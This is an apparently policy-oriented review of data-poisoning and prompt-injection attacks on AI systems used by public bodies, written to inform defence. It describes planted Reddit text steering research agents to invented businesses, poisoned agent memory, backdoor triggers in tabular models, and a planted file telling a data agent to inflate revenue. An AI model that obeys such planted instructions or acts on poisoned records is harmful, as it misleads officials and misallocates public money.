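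In one study, researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Between 17 and 23 percent of the web addresses the systems retrieved led to user-generated content, mostly on Reddit. One YouTube video came up for 11 questions about the same products.

The researchers didn't want to put false information on the real web, so they altered the search results before the agent received them. For each topic, they picked the user-generated page that the agent retrieved most often and added to its search extract about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. In one example, the agent recommended a restaurant in Austin that doesn't exist and cited the altered Reddit page.

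The altered extract reached the agents in 57 to 76 percent of runs, and the invented name appeared in 22 to 37 percent of all reports. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 38 to 51 percent, because it counts only the runs in which the agent received the altered text. For Co-STORM, the two rates combine like this:

0.606 (text reaches the agent) × 0.506 (report then names the product) = 0.307.

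Longer pages weakened the attack without stopping it. The researchers also gave the agents full Reddit threads and planted text in three threads per topic. The planted text made up at most 4 percent of everything the agents retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in 18 to 31 percent of reports.

The topic made a large difference. Questions about weight-loss supplements almost never returned the same user-generated page twice, so the attacker had no good page to alter. The researchers suggest that official health sites dominate those results. The same may be true of questions about tax rates or passport rules, but an official comparing software products or looking into local complaints is more likely to get forum posts. In another test of 460 supplement questions adapted from Reddit posts, 10 percent of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

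Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov checked which sources commercial agents cited for the same 176 questions, but did not attack them, because this would have meant publishing false text on the live web. User-generated pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but 0.4 percent of those from OpenAI's Deep Research, so an agency's exposure may depend heavily on its supplier. The researchers did not measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation. They report that, after an early version of the paper became public, moderators of supplement forums on Reddit said people were already attempting such attacks.

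Searching in several steps offers some protection even in a fixed store. When Zou and colleagues attacked an agent that could search repeatedly before answering, their success rates fell from 97 to 72 percent, from 99 to 58 percent and from 91 to 52 percent.

### False entries in an agent's memory

Some agents also keep a long-term memory. After a task, the agent saves notes, such as a user's preferences or the steps that worked, and retrieves the most relevant ones when a similar task comes up. The memory is another document store, written by the agent itself. Anyone whose messages or files the agent handles may be able to influence what it saves.

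Suppose a contractor's email tells a procurement agent that invoices below £5,000 need no second approval. If the agent saves this as a rule, it may apply the rule weeks later to a different company's invoice, while working for an official who never saw the email. Deleting the email would not remove the saved rule.

Xu and colleagues list three attacks on agent memory, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA. Each plants records that affect what the agent later retrieves, plans or does. The paper classes these attacks with document poisoning because the planted material remains between sessions. For a public body, an agent's memory may be harder to supervise than a folder of guidance, since its notes have no named owner and staff may not know they exist.

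### Who can add text to an official store

The main objection to this view is that outsiders can't write to official stores. The chance that an attack produces a wrong answer is the product of three probabilities:

P(text enters the store) × P(system retrieves it, once there) × P(model follows it, once retrieved).

Experiments on fixed document stores measure how often a poisoned document is retrieved and how often it then changes the model's answer, but they assume the document is already in the store. If the chance of an attacker getting it there is one in a thousand, a 90 percent success rate in the laboratory becomes less than one in a thousand in practice.

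Several researchers accept much of this. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov write that it is often unrealistic to assume an attacker can add to proprietary or curated stores, which is one reason they studied public web pages instead. Chang and colleagues say their attack still needs testing on stores with strict checks on content or access. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any real system would let an attacker add a document.

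The objection is strong for an assistant that uses a small, approved collection of documents, such as GOV.UK Chat or the Army's recruiting chatbot. An outsider would have to take over a staff account, or deceive someone who has one, to change either collection.

Many other collections contain text from outside the organisation. Zou and colleagues name edited Wikipedia pages, malicious websites and insiders as ways to insert poisoned text. A public body is exposed to several more, but how well each would work can only be inferred, because the experiments used public question collections rather than government files.

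Almost anyone can respond to a public consultation. An official reading a response knows that it is one person's opinion. But the software splits documents into passages, and unless the system labels each passage with its source, a passage may not show that a member of the public wrote it. If the passage makes a false claim about current law, the model may receive it in the same form as official guidance. This can happen even when thousands of other responses are honest, because the software ranks passages by how well they match the question.

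Uploaded evidence comes from applicants, appellants and bidders, who often gain from a particular answer. If the assistant searches only one case file at a time, a false document can affect only that case. It can affect other cases if the agency indexes all its case files together so that staff can look for similar decisions.

Supplier manuals usually enter the store because staff trust them, and few people in the agency know the product well enough to spot an error. A supplier could overstate how often a machine needs servicing. An attacker could also break into the supplier's website and change a manual before the agency downloads it.

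Crawled web pages stay reliable only while the same people control them. If a charity, professional body or local organisation lets its domain name lapse, an agency that regularly copies its pages may end up copying text from whoever buys the name. Carlini and colleagues found this weakness in image datasets.

Shared drives are closed to the public but may be open to thousands of employees, so one disgruntled employee or someone with one stolen password could plant a false document. The drives also hold drafts and superseded rules, so a false note about a new limit wouldn't look out of place.

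The first probability is therefore close to 1 for a consultation response or an uploaded letter, and much lower for an approved guidance page. For the open routes, the risk depends mainly on whether the agency puts outside documents in the same index as its own rules. A model that is hard to poison when it searches 500 approved pages could be easy to poison when it searches a whole department's files. Agencies have good reasons to widen the search, because those files contain much of what staff need to know.

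## The view that curated data lakes are themselves exposed

Besides documents, the files that an assistant searches include tables of households, licences, payments and sensor readings. Departments keep these tables in their data lakes and use them to divide money, check claims and plan services. An agency may regard the tables as its safest data because they are curated. People who see the data lake itself as exposed think this confidence is part of the problem.

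A curated table is tiny compared with a web corpus, so each false row makes up a larger share of it. Fewer people also check it. Perhaps a handful of staff ever open a district's housing register, and few of them could tell a real household from an invented one. Yet readers trust official tables more than web pages. Scientific American's *A ‘shadow CDC’ is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data* quotes Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University who studies changes in government data, as saying, "We tend to assume that federal government data is solid."

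In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) makes the general argument that poisoned data, unlike a propaganda campaign, can affect people who never see the original manipulation, because it reaches them through an analytic tool or search result they already rely on. Hershkovitz adds that data-screening tools struggle when an attacker designs the false records to look valid.

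### A false record's route through the lake

Suppose a regional authority divides £10 million for home insulation between two districts in proportion to their numbers of eligible households. The northern district has 4,000 and the southern has 6,000. A contractor that surveys homes in the northern district adds 500 fictitious households to the file it submits.

A contractor's file is only one of the ways false data can enter a curated data lake. An applicant can give a false income on a form, and someone can hold a heater next to a temperature sensor. Another agency's feed may contain false entries that the receiving agency cannot check.

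Software then cleans the file. Typical rules reject a postcode in the wrong format, a negative income or a date of birth in the future. These rules check only that a value is possible, so false values can pass, and the contractor knows from past rejections what the software accepts. Genuine records are often messier than invented ones, because people leave boxes blank and surveyors misspell street names. Strict cleaning may therefore reject more records of real households than of invented ones.

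Next, the software looks for records that describe the same household. It compares names, addresses and dates of birth, scores how well each pair of records agrees, and merges the pairs that score above a threshold. This prevents double counting and would catch a contractor who copied real households, but it will not catch 500 invented households with different names and addresses.

Matching records also creates risks. When two records disagree, a system may keep the newer value, so an attacker who knows someone's name and date of birth could submit a form that overwrites the correct income. An attacker who can change the matching rules could distort the count without inventing anyone. If a looser threshold merged the records of neighbours in the southern district's tower blocks and removed 500 real households from the count, the northern district's share would rise from 40 percent to 42.1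 percent (4,000 of 9,500).

The curated layer then holds a summary table with one row for each district. The finance officer who divides the money sees two numbers, 4,500 and 6,000, but no data on individual households.

### What 500 false rows are worth

With k false records, the northern district's share of the money is

(4,000 + k) / (10,000 + k).

With no false records, the northern district's share is 40 percent, or £4 million. With 500 false records, it is 4,500 / 10,500, or 42.9 percent, about £4,286,000. The northern district gains about £286,000 and the southern district loses the same amount. The fund should have provided £1,000 for every real household, but it now provides £1,071 in the north and £952 in the south.

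Unlike someone trying to teach a language model a false belief, the attacker here can calculate the result in advance. The first false record brings in about £600, and all 500 bring in an average of £571 each.

Every row passes the format checks. An analyst who compared the table with last year's might question the 12.5 percent rise in the northern district, but an extra 100 households a year for five years would look like ordinary growth.

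If an official asks an assistant how much the northern district should receive, the assistant writes a database query, counts the rows and answers £4.29 million. Its arithmetic is correct, but the figure is wrong, and checking it against the source only confirms it because the source contains the same error.

This is fraud, and governments dealt with invented households long before they had AI assistants. The old remedies still work, and an inspector who visited 20 of the addresses would probably uncover the scheme. But inspectors need a reason to visit, and as an agency automates more decisions, fewer people read individual rows and notice something odd.

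### Warfarin doses and poisoned medical records

A table can also cause harm through a model that learns from it. The standard demonstration concerns warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies between patients, and too much causes bleeding while too little allows clots. A research consortium pooled medical records so that models could predict each patient's dose from personal details, genes and other medicines.

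Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, added false records to 1,400 of these real ones. They trained linear regression models, which predict the dose as a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics. To design the false records, they trained a model on real and false records together, measured its error, and changed each false record in the direction that increased the error. They repeated this until the error stopped growing. Every value stayed within the range of the real data, so a check for impossible values would have found nothing.

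The study tested four regression methods. With one of them, LASSO, half of the patients had their predicted dose changed by at least 139 percent when false records made up 20 percent of the training data, and a tenth had it changed by at least 359 percent. (The paper's text calls the 139 percent figure an average, but its table of results shows that it is the median.) The median patient took 30 mg a week before the attack, and an increase of 139 percent would raise that to about 72 mg. When false records made up 8 percent of the data, half of the predicted doses still changed by at least 75 percent.

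The attack also worked when the researchers designed the false records using a different sample of patients, so an attacker doesn't need a copy of the exact training data. Hershkovitz cites the warfarin work as proof that small changes to medical data can misdirect a model. But the 2018 experiment is weak evidence that small changes are enough, because one false record in five is a lot to plant in a curated dataset.

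*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) provides better support for this view. The warfarin dataset it uses came from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7 percent of the data on average. The researchers therefore added only 2 percent poisoned data, roughly what one dishonest contributor could send. Their method requires no knowledge of the model. It keeps the characteristics of a realistic patient and moves the dose to the opposite end of the plausible range.

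Across seven types of model, the typical prediction error rose by 29 percent. The share of patients whose predicted dose was within 20 percent of the correct one fell by about 21 percent. These effects are much milder than the 2018 result, but they came from a tenth as much poison.

One of the seven, Huber regression, hardly changed, because it limits the influence of records that lie far from the general pattern. Jagielski and colleagues had found it a poor defence against their own, more carefully optimised false records. A more robust model therefore helps against only some attackers.

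No patient took a dose based on these models' predictions, and doctors adjust warfarin after regular blood tests, so they would probably correct a wrong dose. If a poisoned model wrongly scores an applicant as high-risk, there may be no regular check to catch the error.

### One false label in a live table

In the warfarin experiments, the false records had no effect until someone trained a model on them. Newer systems called tabular foundation models remove that delay. They are trained in advance, mostly on artificial tables, and use an organisation's own labelled rows as input when they make a prediction. Some data platforms can run such a model directly on the table that holds the records.

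A benefits office might keep a table of past claims, each labelled "genuine" or "suspicious", which a language model reads to label new claims. Someone planning to submit a false claim knows exactly what it will contain, so an accomplice in the office could add a copy to the table beforehand, labelled "genuine".

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this kind of attack on two models, TabICL and TabPFN, using 30 public datasets. The models read up to 2,400 rows for each prediction. Alparslan took cases that a model classified correctly and replaced one of the rows with an exact copy of the case, with the wrong label. On average, one copy reversed 53 percent of TabICL's correct predictions and 65 percent of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed almost all of them. The reversals were due to the wrong labels, since the same copies with the right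 label reversed only one prediction in the whole study.

TabPFN decides by a weighted vote among the rows, and the weights show how one false row can change the result. In the cases that one false copy reversed, rows with the wrong label held 11 percent of the vote before the attack. Afterwards the false copy held 31 percent, and the genuine rows with that label held 45 percent. The copy reversed the decision partly by increasing the weight of those genuine rows, since its own share was not enough.

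The models' performance on other cases barely changed, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal the attack. The attacker can also delete the false row after the model makes the prediction, so an auditor who later inspects the table will find nothing wrong.

Alparslan points out a clear weakness in this attack, which is that software that looks for duplicates before each prediction would find an exact copy. One false copy also never reversed the prediction if the table already held an identical case with the correct label. All the datasets contained only numbers and had only two possible labels, so results may differ on a real claims table, which mixes text and codes.

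Older methods can be just as vulnerable. After Alparslan retrained them on a table with one false copy, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reversed 98.7 percent of its correct predictions, while a logistic regression reversed 1.8 percent.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested how much freedom an attacker needs. They gave TabICL and an earlier version of TabPFN 2,000 labelled records of network traffic and asked them to spot cyberattacks. The researchers had added a trigger to ten of the records and labelled those ten harmless. TabPFN then classified malicious traffic with the same trigger as harmless in 96 percent of cases, and TabICL did so in 99.7 percent. However, one version of the trigger set some measurements ten standard deviations above average, which a simple range check would probably catch.

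Cruder changes had much less effect, so an attacker who can write one well-placed row is more dangerous than one who can corrupt a hundred at random. With 10 percent of labels corrupted and no trigger, both models still classified more than 99 percent of ordinary test records correctly. When the team changed no records and only chose which genuine, correctly labelled ones the models were given, accuracy did not fall systematically.

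The labels in an agency's table usually come from people, such as caseworkers or contractors paid to sort records. *Poison the Well*, an Australian policy paper on language models by Falk and Brown, treats human labelling as a security threat in its own right. A false label is hard to spot because it often records a judgement. A reviewer can check whether a household exists, but may not be able to tell whether a caseworker was wrong to call a claim suspicious two years ago.

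### False descriptions of true data

An assistant that answers questions from a database relies on metadata to decide which tables and columns to use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Agents Under Attack* that an attacker can hide false content in column descriptions and other metadata as well as in table cells.

In their example, an analyst asks an AI assistant for total revenue. The comment on the revenue column says the stored amounts are correct as they stand, but the assistant also finds a file, planted by an attacker, with a note to multiply all revenue by 1.5. Because it has no rule for which source takes precedence, it follows the file and reports a figure 50 percent too high, even though every amount in the table is correct. Some experts would call this prompt injection because the note is an instruction.

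The attacker in this example needs no account on the system. An outside supplier provides the file, and an honest employee later sets off the attack by asking an ordinary question. Wang and colleagues tested 14 techniques on six systems, including two commercial ones, Databricks Genie and BigQuery, and report substantial vulnerabilities. The techniques include stealing data and wasting computing power, so the finding covers more than wrong answers.

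The insulation fund could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the table has one column for households surveyed and another for households eligible. If someone swaps the columns' descriptions, the assistant will divide the money using the wrong column, and checking the rows won't reveal the error.

### Insiders

Most of these attacks are easiest for someone who already has permission to edit the data. Müller and colleagues list possible motives for poisoning medical records, including a personal grudge, low pay, a bet on a company's share price and political aims. Hershkovitz also names insiders among the likely attackers, along with states, criminals and commercial rivals.

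Access controls do little against an insider whose job requires access. The system's log may record a malicious edit, but the edit will look like hundreds of others by the same person.

The chance of discovering an insider's change depends on where it is made. If a clerk alters the curated table, the raw copy still holds the original value, and rebuilding the table from it will expose the difference. If the clerk enters a false record at the source, every layer contains it and a rebuild reproduces it. A changed cleaning rule falls between these two cases, because the raw data remains intact but each rebuild applies the bad rule again.

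Evidence of real insider poisoning is thin. Of the four main cases Hershkovitz uses to illustrate the threat, only the warfarin research concerns curated records, and it was an experiment. Insiders may rarely poison data, or agencies may record the cases they find as fraud or misconduct without asking whether an AI system used the data.

### Undocumented changes to US health data

There is better evidence that official data can change without notice. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025, *The Lancet*) describes a Department of Veterans Affairs dataset on veterans' use of health care in 2021. The dataset was published in 2022 and stayed unmodified until 5 March 2025, when somebody renamed the "gender" column "sex" and made the same change in the title and description. On 1 May, the log that should list such changes was still empty.

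Galvin (2025), in *Trump officials ‘secretly’ changed US health data in ‘gender ideology’ crackdown*, reports on an analysis of 232 health datasets that agencies edited between late January and late March 2025, excluding those they update regularly. Agencies had substantially altered about half of the datasets and acknowledged the changes in only 15 of those. In 106 datasets, the agency had replaced "gender" with "sex".

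The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* reports that the changes affected categories, such as column headings, in 89 datasets and descriptive text in about 25. Freilich and Kesselheim compared the wording with older copies in the Internet Archive but did not check the numbers, so it is unknown whether any figures changed.

The agencies were editing their own data, and Freilich and Kesselheim suspect that they did so to comply with a presidential order to remove "gender ideology". Nothing in the analysis suggests that anyone wanted to make a model or an analyst give wrong answers, so this was not poisoning in the usual sense. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the change made the descriptions more consistent, because the agency had previously used both words for the same data.

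Renaming a column can still lead to a wrong answer. Some people answer a question about gender differently from one about sex, so the new name may no longer describe the responses in the column. A careful researcher could look up the original questionnaire, but an assistant that chooses columns by their headings probably wouldn't.

Official tables can also mislead when agencies stop updating them. NBC News' *Dozens of CDC databases aren't being updated* (2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention updated 82 databases at least once a month at the start of 2025, and that 38 of them had gone out of date without explanation by the end of October. An assistant that queries one of those 38 for the latest vaccination rate may present an old figure as the current one.

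Freilich and Kesselheim could find the altered wording only because the Internet Archive had kept earlier copies. Many datasets had no archived copy, so the ones they compared may not be typical. A state agency that loads federal tables into its own data lake would have imported the new headings with the next update, and would have had nothing to compare them with unless it had kept the previous files.

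## The view that provenance checks and supplier assurance make the risk manageable

The changes to the US health datasets were discovered because an outside archive happened to hold older copies. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that organisations keep that kind of record themselves for all the data their AI systems use. The information sheet comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

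The agencies treat poisoning as a supply-chain problem. They want organisations to control where data comes from and who may change it, and to record every change. They don't expect anyone to find false statements by reading through a huge dataset. Many attacks depend on altering approved data unnoticed. If that becomes impossible, an attacker has to corrupt the data at its source or act under an identity that investigators can trace. The agencies claim only that good supply-chain management "can reduce the risk".

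In March 2026, agencies from eight countries wrote in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published by New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ), that adversaries are already poisoning training data. They cite earlier joint reporting, apparently the 2025 sheet, which explains how such attacks would work but names no victim.

### Hashes and signatures

To guard against split-view poisoning through lapsed web addresses, NSA and its partners recommend that curators publish a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of each item, as some image datasets already do. Anyone who downloads the data later can then discard items that have changed. The agencies also want curators to download their own lists again periodically and review or remove anything that has changed.

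A hash check can miss tampering if a council keeps its fee guidance and the hashes in the same folder, because someone who can replace the guidance can replace the hash too.

Digital signatures let people check who signed a document and whether it has changed since. Each editor has a private key that nobody else holds and a matching public key that anyone may have. To sign a document, software computes its hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key signed that exact text, but can't produce a new signature. The agencies recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who holds which key, links the signature to a named person.

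Requiring signatures could help considerably with retrieval. If the indexing software rejects any guidance that lacks an official's signature, a forged notice about a new savings limit never reaches the assistant. The same check would keep consultation responses and uploaded letters out of the index that holds the council's own rules. Officials would first have to read and sign several thousand old documents.

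### Ledgers and access controls

An append-only ledger protects the history of the data. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function. If someone alters record 1, then h₁ changes, and so does every later hash. The attacker would have to recompute the whole chain, and anyone who had kept a copy of the latest hash would notice. The agencies want corrections to appear as new entries with a note of what changed. They advise checking the database before every training run and abandoning the run if the check fails.

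An append-only ledger would preserve the evidence in two cases from the research on data lakes. Alparslan's attacker can delete the false row once the model has used it, but the ledger would keep the row, with the time and the account that added it. When somebody renamed the "gender" column in the Veterans Affairs dataset, nobody filled in the public log, but a ledger would have recorded the change. The agencies accept that organisations sometimes need to delete old material, so a ledger may be incomplete in practice.

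Access controls limit who can add an entry. The agencies advise sorting data by sensitivity and restricting access to each class accordingly. A licensing clerk, or a thief with the clerk's password, then couldn't edit the housing register, though the clerk who maintains that register would still have access.

NCSC-NZ and its partners also recommend quarantining external data. The organisation holds the new data on an isolated system, scans it for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and moves it inside only after it passes. This helps most against malware and crude tampering. A well-made false record would probably pass, for the same reasons that it passes a data lake's cleaning rules.

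### Random snapshots and agreement between sources

A hash can only verify data against an approved original, and some sources change too often to have one. For Wikipedia, the agencies follow Carlini and colleagues in recommending copying pages in random order and allowing time for review before release, to stop frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page just before it is copied. The agencies admit that both measures depend on people who can recognise a malicious edit.

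For crawled web pages, which have no approved original or trusted editor, the agencies recommend checking for consensus. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

The arithmetic looks good. Suppose that each of five websites has a 10 percent chance of giving a false income limit, independently of the others, and that the software accepts a figure only if at least three sites agree on it. The chance that three or more sites are false is

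10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9 percent, and even then they would have to give the same false figure.

But websites copy one another, and one attacker can own five of them. A consensus rule also discards true statements that appear only once. When a benefit rate goes up, the new figure appears first on one official page while hundreds of older pages still give last year's, so the rule would choose the old figure. The agencies call attempts to decide which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". That is fair for the web as a whole but poor advice for a benefit rate, because the department that sets the rate should outrank any number of other sites.

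### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the contractor who invented 500 households for the insulation fund signs the survey file before sending it. The hash matches, the signature is valid and the ledger records the delivery. The signature proves who supplied the records and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the households exist, so the authority still pays the northern district about £286,000 too much.

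NCSC-NZ and its partners caution that hashes and signatures show only that data matches what the source published, and can't detect changes made before publication. The 2025 sheet similarly warns that content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, don't establish whether the content is true. If a page was already wrong when the curator took its hash, the wrong version passes the check and a later correction fails it.

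A signature on a raw file also doesn't cover the tables that software builds from it. When a cleaning program merges and reformats records, it produces a new file with a new hash, and the system will sign that file even if someone has loosened the matching rule. So the cleaning rules, column descriptions and catalogue need the same protection as the records. The agencies ask organisations to validate and secure metadata. Lineage tracking would record every step from the raw file to the final table, but NCSC-NZ and its partners describe such methods as still in development.

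Provenance is most useful once someone has found a problem. If an inspector discovers that one address is invented, the authority can pull every file from the same contractor and recalculate the shares without them. If it had no record of who supplied each file, it would have to recheck the whole register. Provenance may also deter contractors who expect to be identified if they cheat, but it is a much weaker deterrent against a foreign intelligence service or a thief who signs with someone else's key.

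One rule of thumb in the 2025 sheet could mislead an agency. Under that rule, a slow change in a model's performance more likely indicates data drift, and an abrupt change more likely indicates an attack. But a contractor who adds 100 households a year causes a slow change, and a backdoor may cause no measurable change until its trigger appears.

### What a buyer can learn about a commercial model

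All these controls require the organisation to hold the data. A department that licenses a commercial language model has never seen the training text, so it depends on what the supplier tells it.

The agencies ask the developer to give assurances about its data and sources, and to certify formally that the training data contained no *known* compromised material. They advise caution with any model that comes without such assurances.

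The certificate covers only "known" poison, so a developer who has never searched its corpus for any could sign it honestly. The agencies have a good reason for not asking for more. They write that filtering at web scale is "a best-effort endeavor", and nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for it. They would like developers to describe their filters and supply test results showing how well they work. Those results would give a buyer some evidence, but not a guarantee that the corpus is free of poison.

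Another part of the agencies' advice, taken literally, would rule out most commercial language models. The agencies do not recommend web-crawled data for organisations that lack the resources to check it. No department can check trillions of tokens, and its suppliers rely heavily on crawled text. For bought models, the agencies instead advise choosing a reliable supplier. They describe the most reliable suppliers as those who give assurance that they do everything possible to keep poisoned data out, so the buyer still has to trust what the supplier says about itself.

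Commercial developers rarely publish enough for anyone to check that account. Fewer than half of the state technology chiefs in NASCIO's survey required disclosure by software providers. In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, an opinion piece from the University of Southampton, Sackley points out that safety audits concentrate on a model's outputs rather than its training data. He adds that the UK has no standard or certification for a trusted training dataset.

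*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), is the nearest thing to a common standard. It warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data after training, "if at all", and therefore requires them to document where their public training data came from and how they obtained it. It recommends logging each page's address and download time, so that when someone reports a poisoned page, the developer can check whether the model was trained on it.

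However, the standard only recommends that developers pass their documentation to customers, so a supplier could keep a complete log and comply fully without showing any of it to the department.

The standard also requires the department itself to assess external suppliers and to repeat evaluations on a released model before using it. If the department chooses a poorly documented model, it must justify the choice in writing, add controls to limit the risk and share the document with the model's users. A lack of alternatives counts as a justification, and many departments could probably give that reason.

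NCSC-NZ and its partners want buyers to obtain an AI bill of materials, a list of the datasets, models and software that went into a product. A department could use the list to check quickly whether it uses a component later found to be compromised. The list would not reveal an unknown attack, because an entry such as "Common Crawl" would be accurate even if 250 of the pages were poisoned.

### Contracts

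A buyer that can't inspect the data can still try to hold the supplier liable for faults. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, an article by the UK law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, recommends contracts with data-integrity warranties, audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents and an explicit allocation of liability. The firm also notes that removing the damage often means retraining the model, so prevention is more realistic than repair.

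These terms give a supplier a reason to be careful. They work less well for a targeted falsehood, because the buyer must first notice the wrong answers and then show that they came from poisoned training data rather than ordinary error. A hospital trust or a county is also unlikely to win special terms from a company with millions of customers. Buyers could share the work of assurance, and techUK, the UK technology trade association, argues in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* for evidence that several buyers can reuse.

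### Open-weight models

With a hosted commercial model, the department sends its questions to the supplier's servers. It never holds the parameters, so it can't compute their hash, and the supplier can change the model suddenly. ETSI recommends that developers offer previews and numbered versions, which let customers repeat their tests before a change takes effect.

With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the department can check the file against the developer's published hash, keep that exact version for years and test it as often as it likes. It can also inspect the parameters, which some backdoor detection methods require.

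The hash shows only that the department has the file the developer released, not what data the developer used to train the model. Models described as "open" usually have public parameters but not public training data. Where the corpus is public too, as with Dolma 3, outsiders can search it for a page that someone has reported. NCSC-NZ and its partners also suggest releasing a model's components with build instructions, so that a user can rebuild the model and compare checksums. That works for ordinary software, but rebuilding a large language model means paying to train it again.

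Open models carry a further risk because anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name. The same guidance reports that model files containing malicious code still get past the security checks of popular sharing platforms. It advises treating everything from the web as untrusted and using file formats that hold only parameters and can't run code.

A free download also normally comes without a supplier to sue. ETSI says that some of the duties its standard places on developers apply less to systems built on open-source models. A council that fine-tunes a downloaded model is itself a developer under the standard, which includes anyone who adapts a model. The council then has to document the training data for its own changes, though it still knows nothing about the data used to train the original model.

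### Legal duties in late 2026

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets the clearest legal duty. Providers of high-risk AI systems must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits.

This duty does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, an assistant that only answers general questions about the rules will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

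The Act has separate rules for the underlying language models. Penningtons Manches Cooper note that developers of general-purpose models have to disclose their training data sources. The law requires only a public summary, so a buyer can learn what kinds of data the developer used but can't look up a particular poisoned page.

In the United States, the 2025 information sheet is still advisory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* "encouraged" federal agencies, defence contractors and infrastructure operators to follow it. Congress went further for defence in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The section lists data poisoning among the supply-chain risks and provides for making the framework a condition of contracts, but suppliers have no obligation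 under the framework until the Pentagon writes those conditions.

Civilian agencies have a narrower rule. The White House Office of Management and Budget told them in Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, to obtain basic documentation when they buy language models, including a model, system or data card. The memorandum is mainly about political bias, and a card can describe training in a few paragraphs without listing any data sources.

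Britain relies on voluntary measures. In 2025 the government's science and technology department, DSIT, published the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. The government submitted the code to the standards body ETSI as the basis for an international standard and promised to update it to match that standard. ETSI adopted the European version on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to do the same. The standard binds only organisations that choose to follow it or are required to by law or contract.

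techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (January 2026) reported that the British code would soon be updated. The government's web page for the code showed no update by May, and the government has since abolished the department. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers by Long, Blythe and colleagues (2026), still describes the code as voluntary.

According to Mondaq's *Procuring With Strategic Intent And A Focus On National Security*, a British procurement note from summer 2026 requires central government departments to involve a lead ministry when they plan certain AI purchases. These include systems that handle sensitive personal information where the AI is worth £5 million or more. The note is meant to ensure a secure national supply of technology, not clean training data, and it only encourages councils to follow it.

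Parliament is also considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend minimum security standards to more IT providers. In October 2026, the government announced that it might strengthen the bill against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the plans put "no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). According to Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster LBC, the House of Lords has added a clause on incidents in which people lose oversight or control of an AI agent. The clause probably wouldn't cover a benefits assistant that quotes a planted income limit, because the assistant is working as designed.

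## The view that ordinary errors and gaps matter more than poisoning

Sceptics about poisoning think that ordinary faults cause nearly all the wrong answers that officials and citizens receive, and that warnings about attackers distract from fixing these faults. For example, a benefits assistant can quote a wrong income limit because the model hallucinated the figure, the guidance is two years old, or no official page covers the question.

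Part of their case is arithmetic, shown here with invented figures. Suppose a department's assistant answers 100,000 questions a year and gets 5 percent wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes 5,000 wrong answers. If an attacker has poisoned a topic that comes up in 0.2 percent of questions, and the attack works 90 percent of the time, that adds 180 wrong answers. If one department in ten suffers such an attack, the average is 18 per department. An attacker would pick a topic where a wrong answer does unusual harm, but each poisoned answer would have to do almost 280 times as much damage as an ordinary one for the two totals to match.

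### Two official failures without an attacker

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages to explain city rules to business owners. The news outlet The Markup tested it in March 2024. The chatbot told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and shops that they could refuse cash. All of this was wrong, but nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with the city's pages. Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and defended it as a pilot. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, said in January 2026 that he planned to shut it down to save money.

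In Australia, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in 2025, cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, spotted the false references. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version in October that it had used a language model, and it agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed.

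In both cases, someone found the fault by comparing the output with the law or the literature. The same check would catch many poisoned answers, which is one reason sceptics would rather fund it than a search for attackers.

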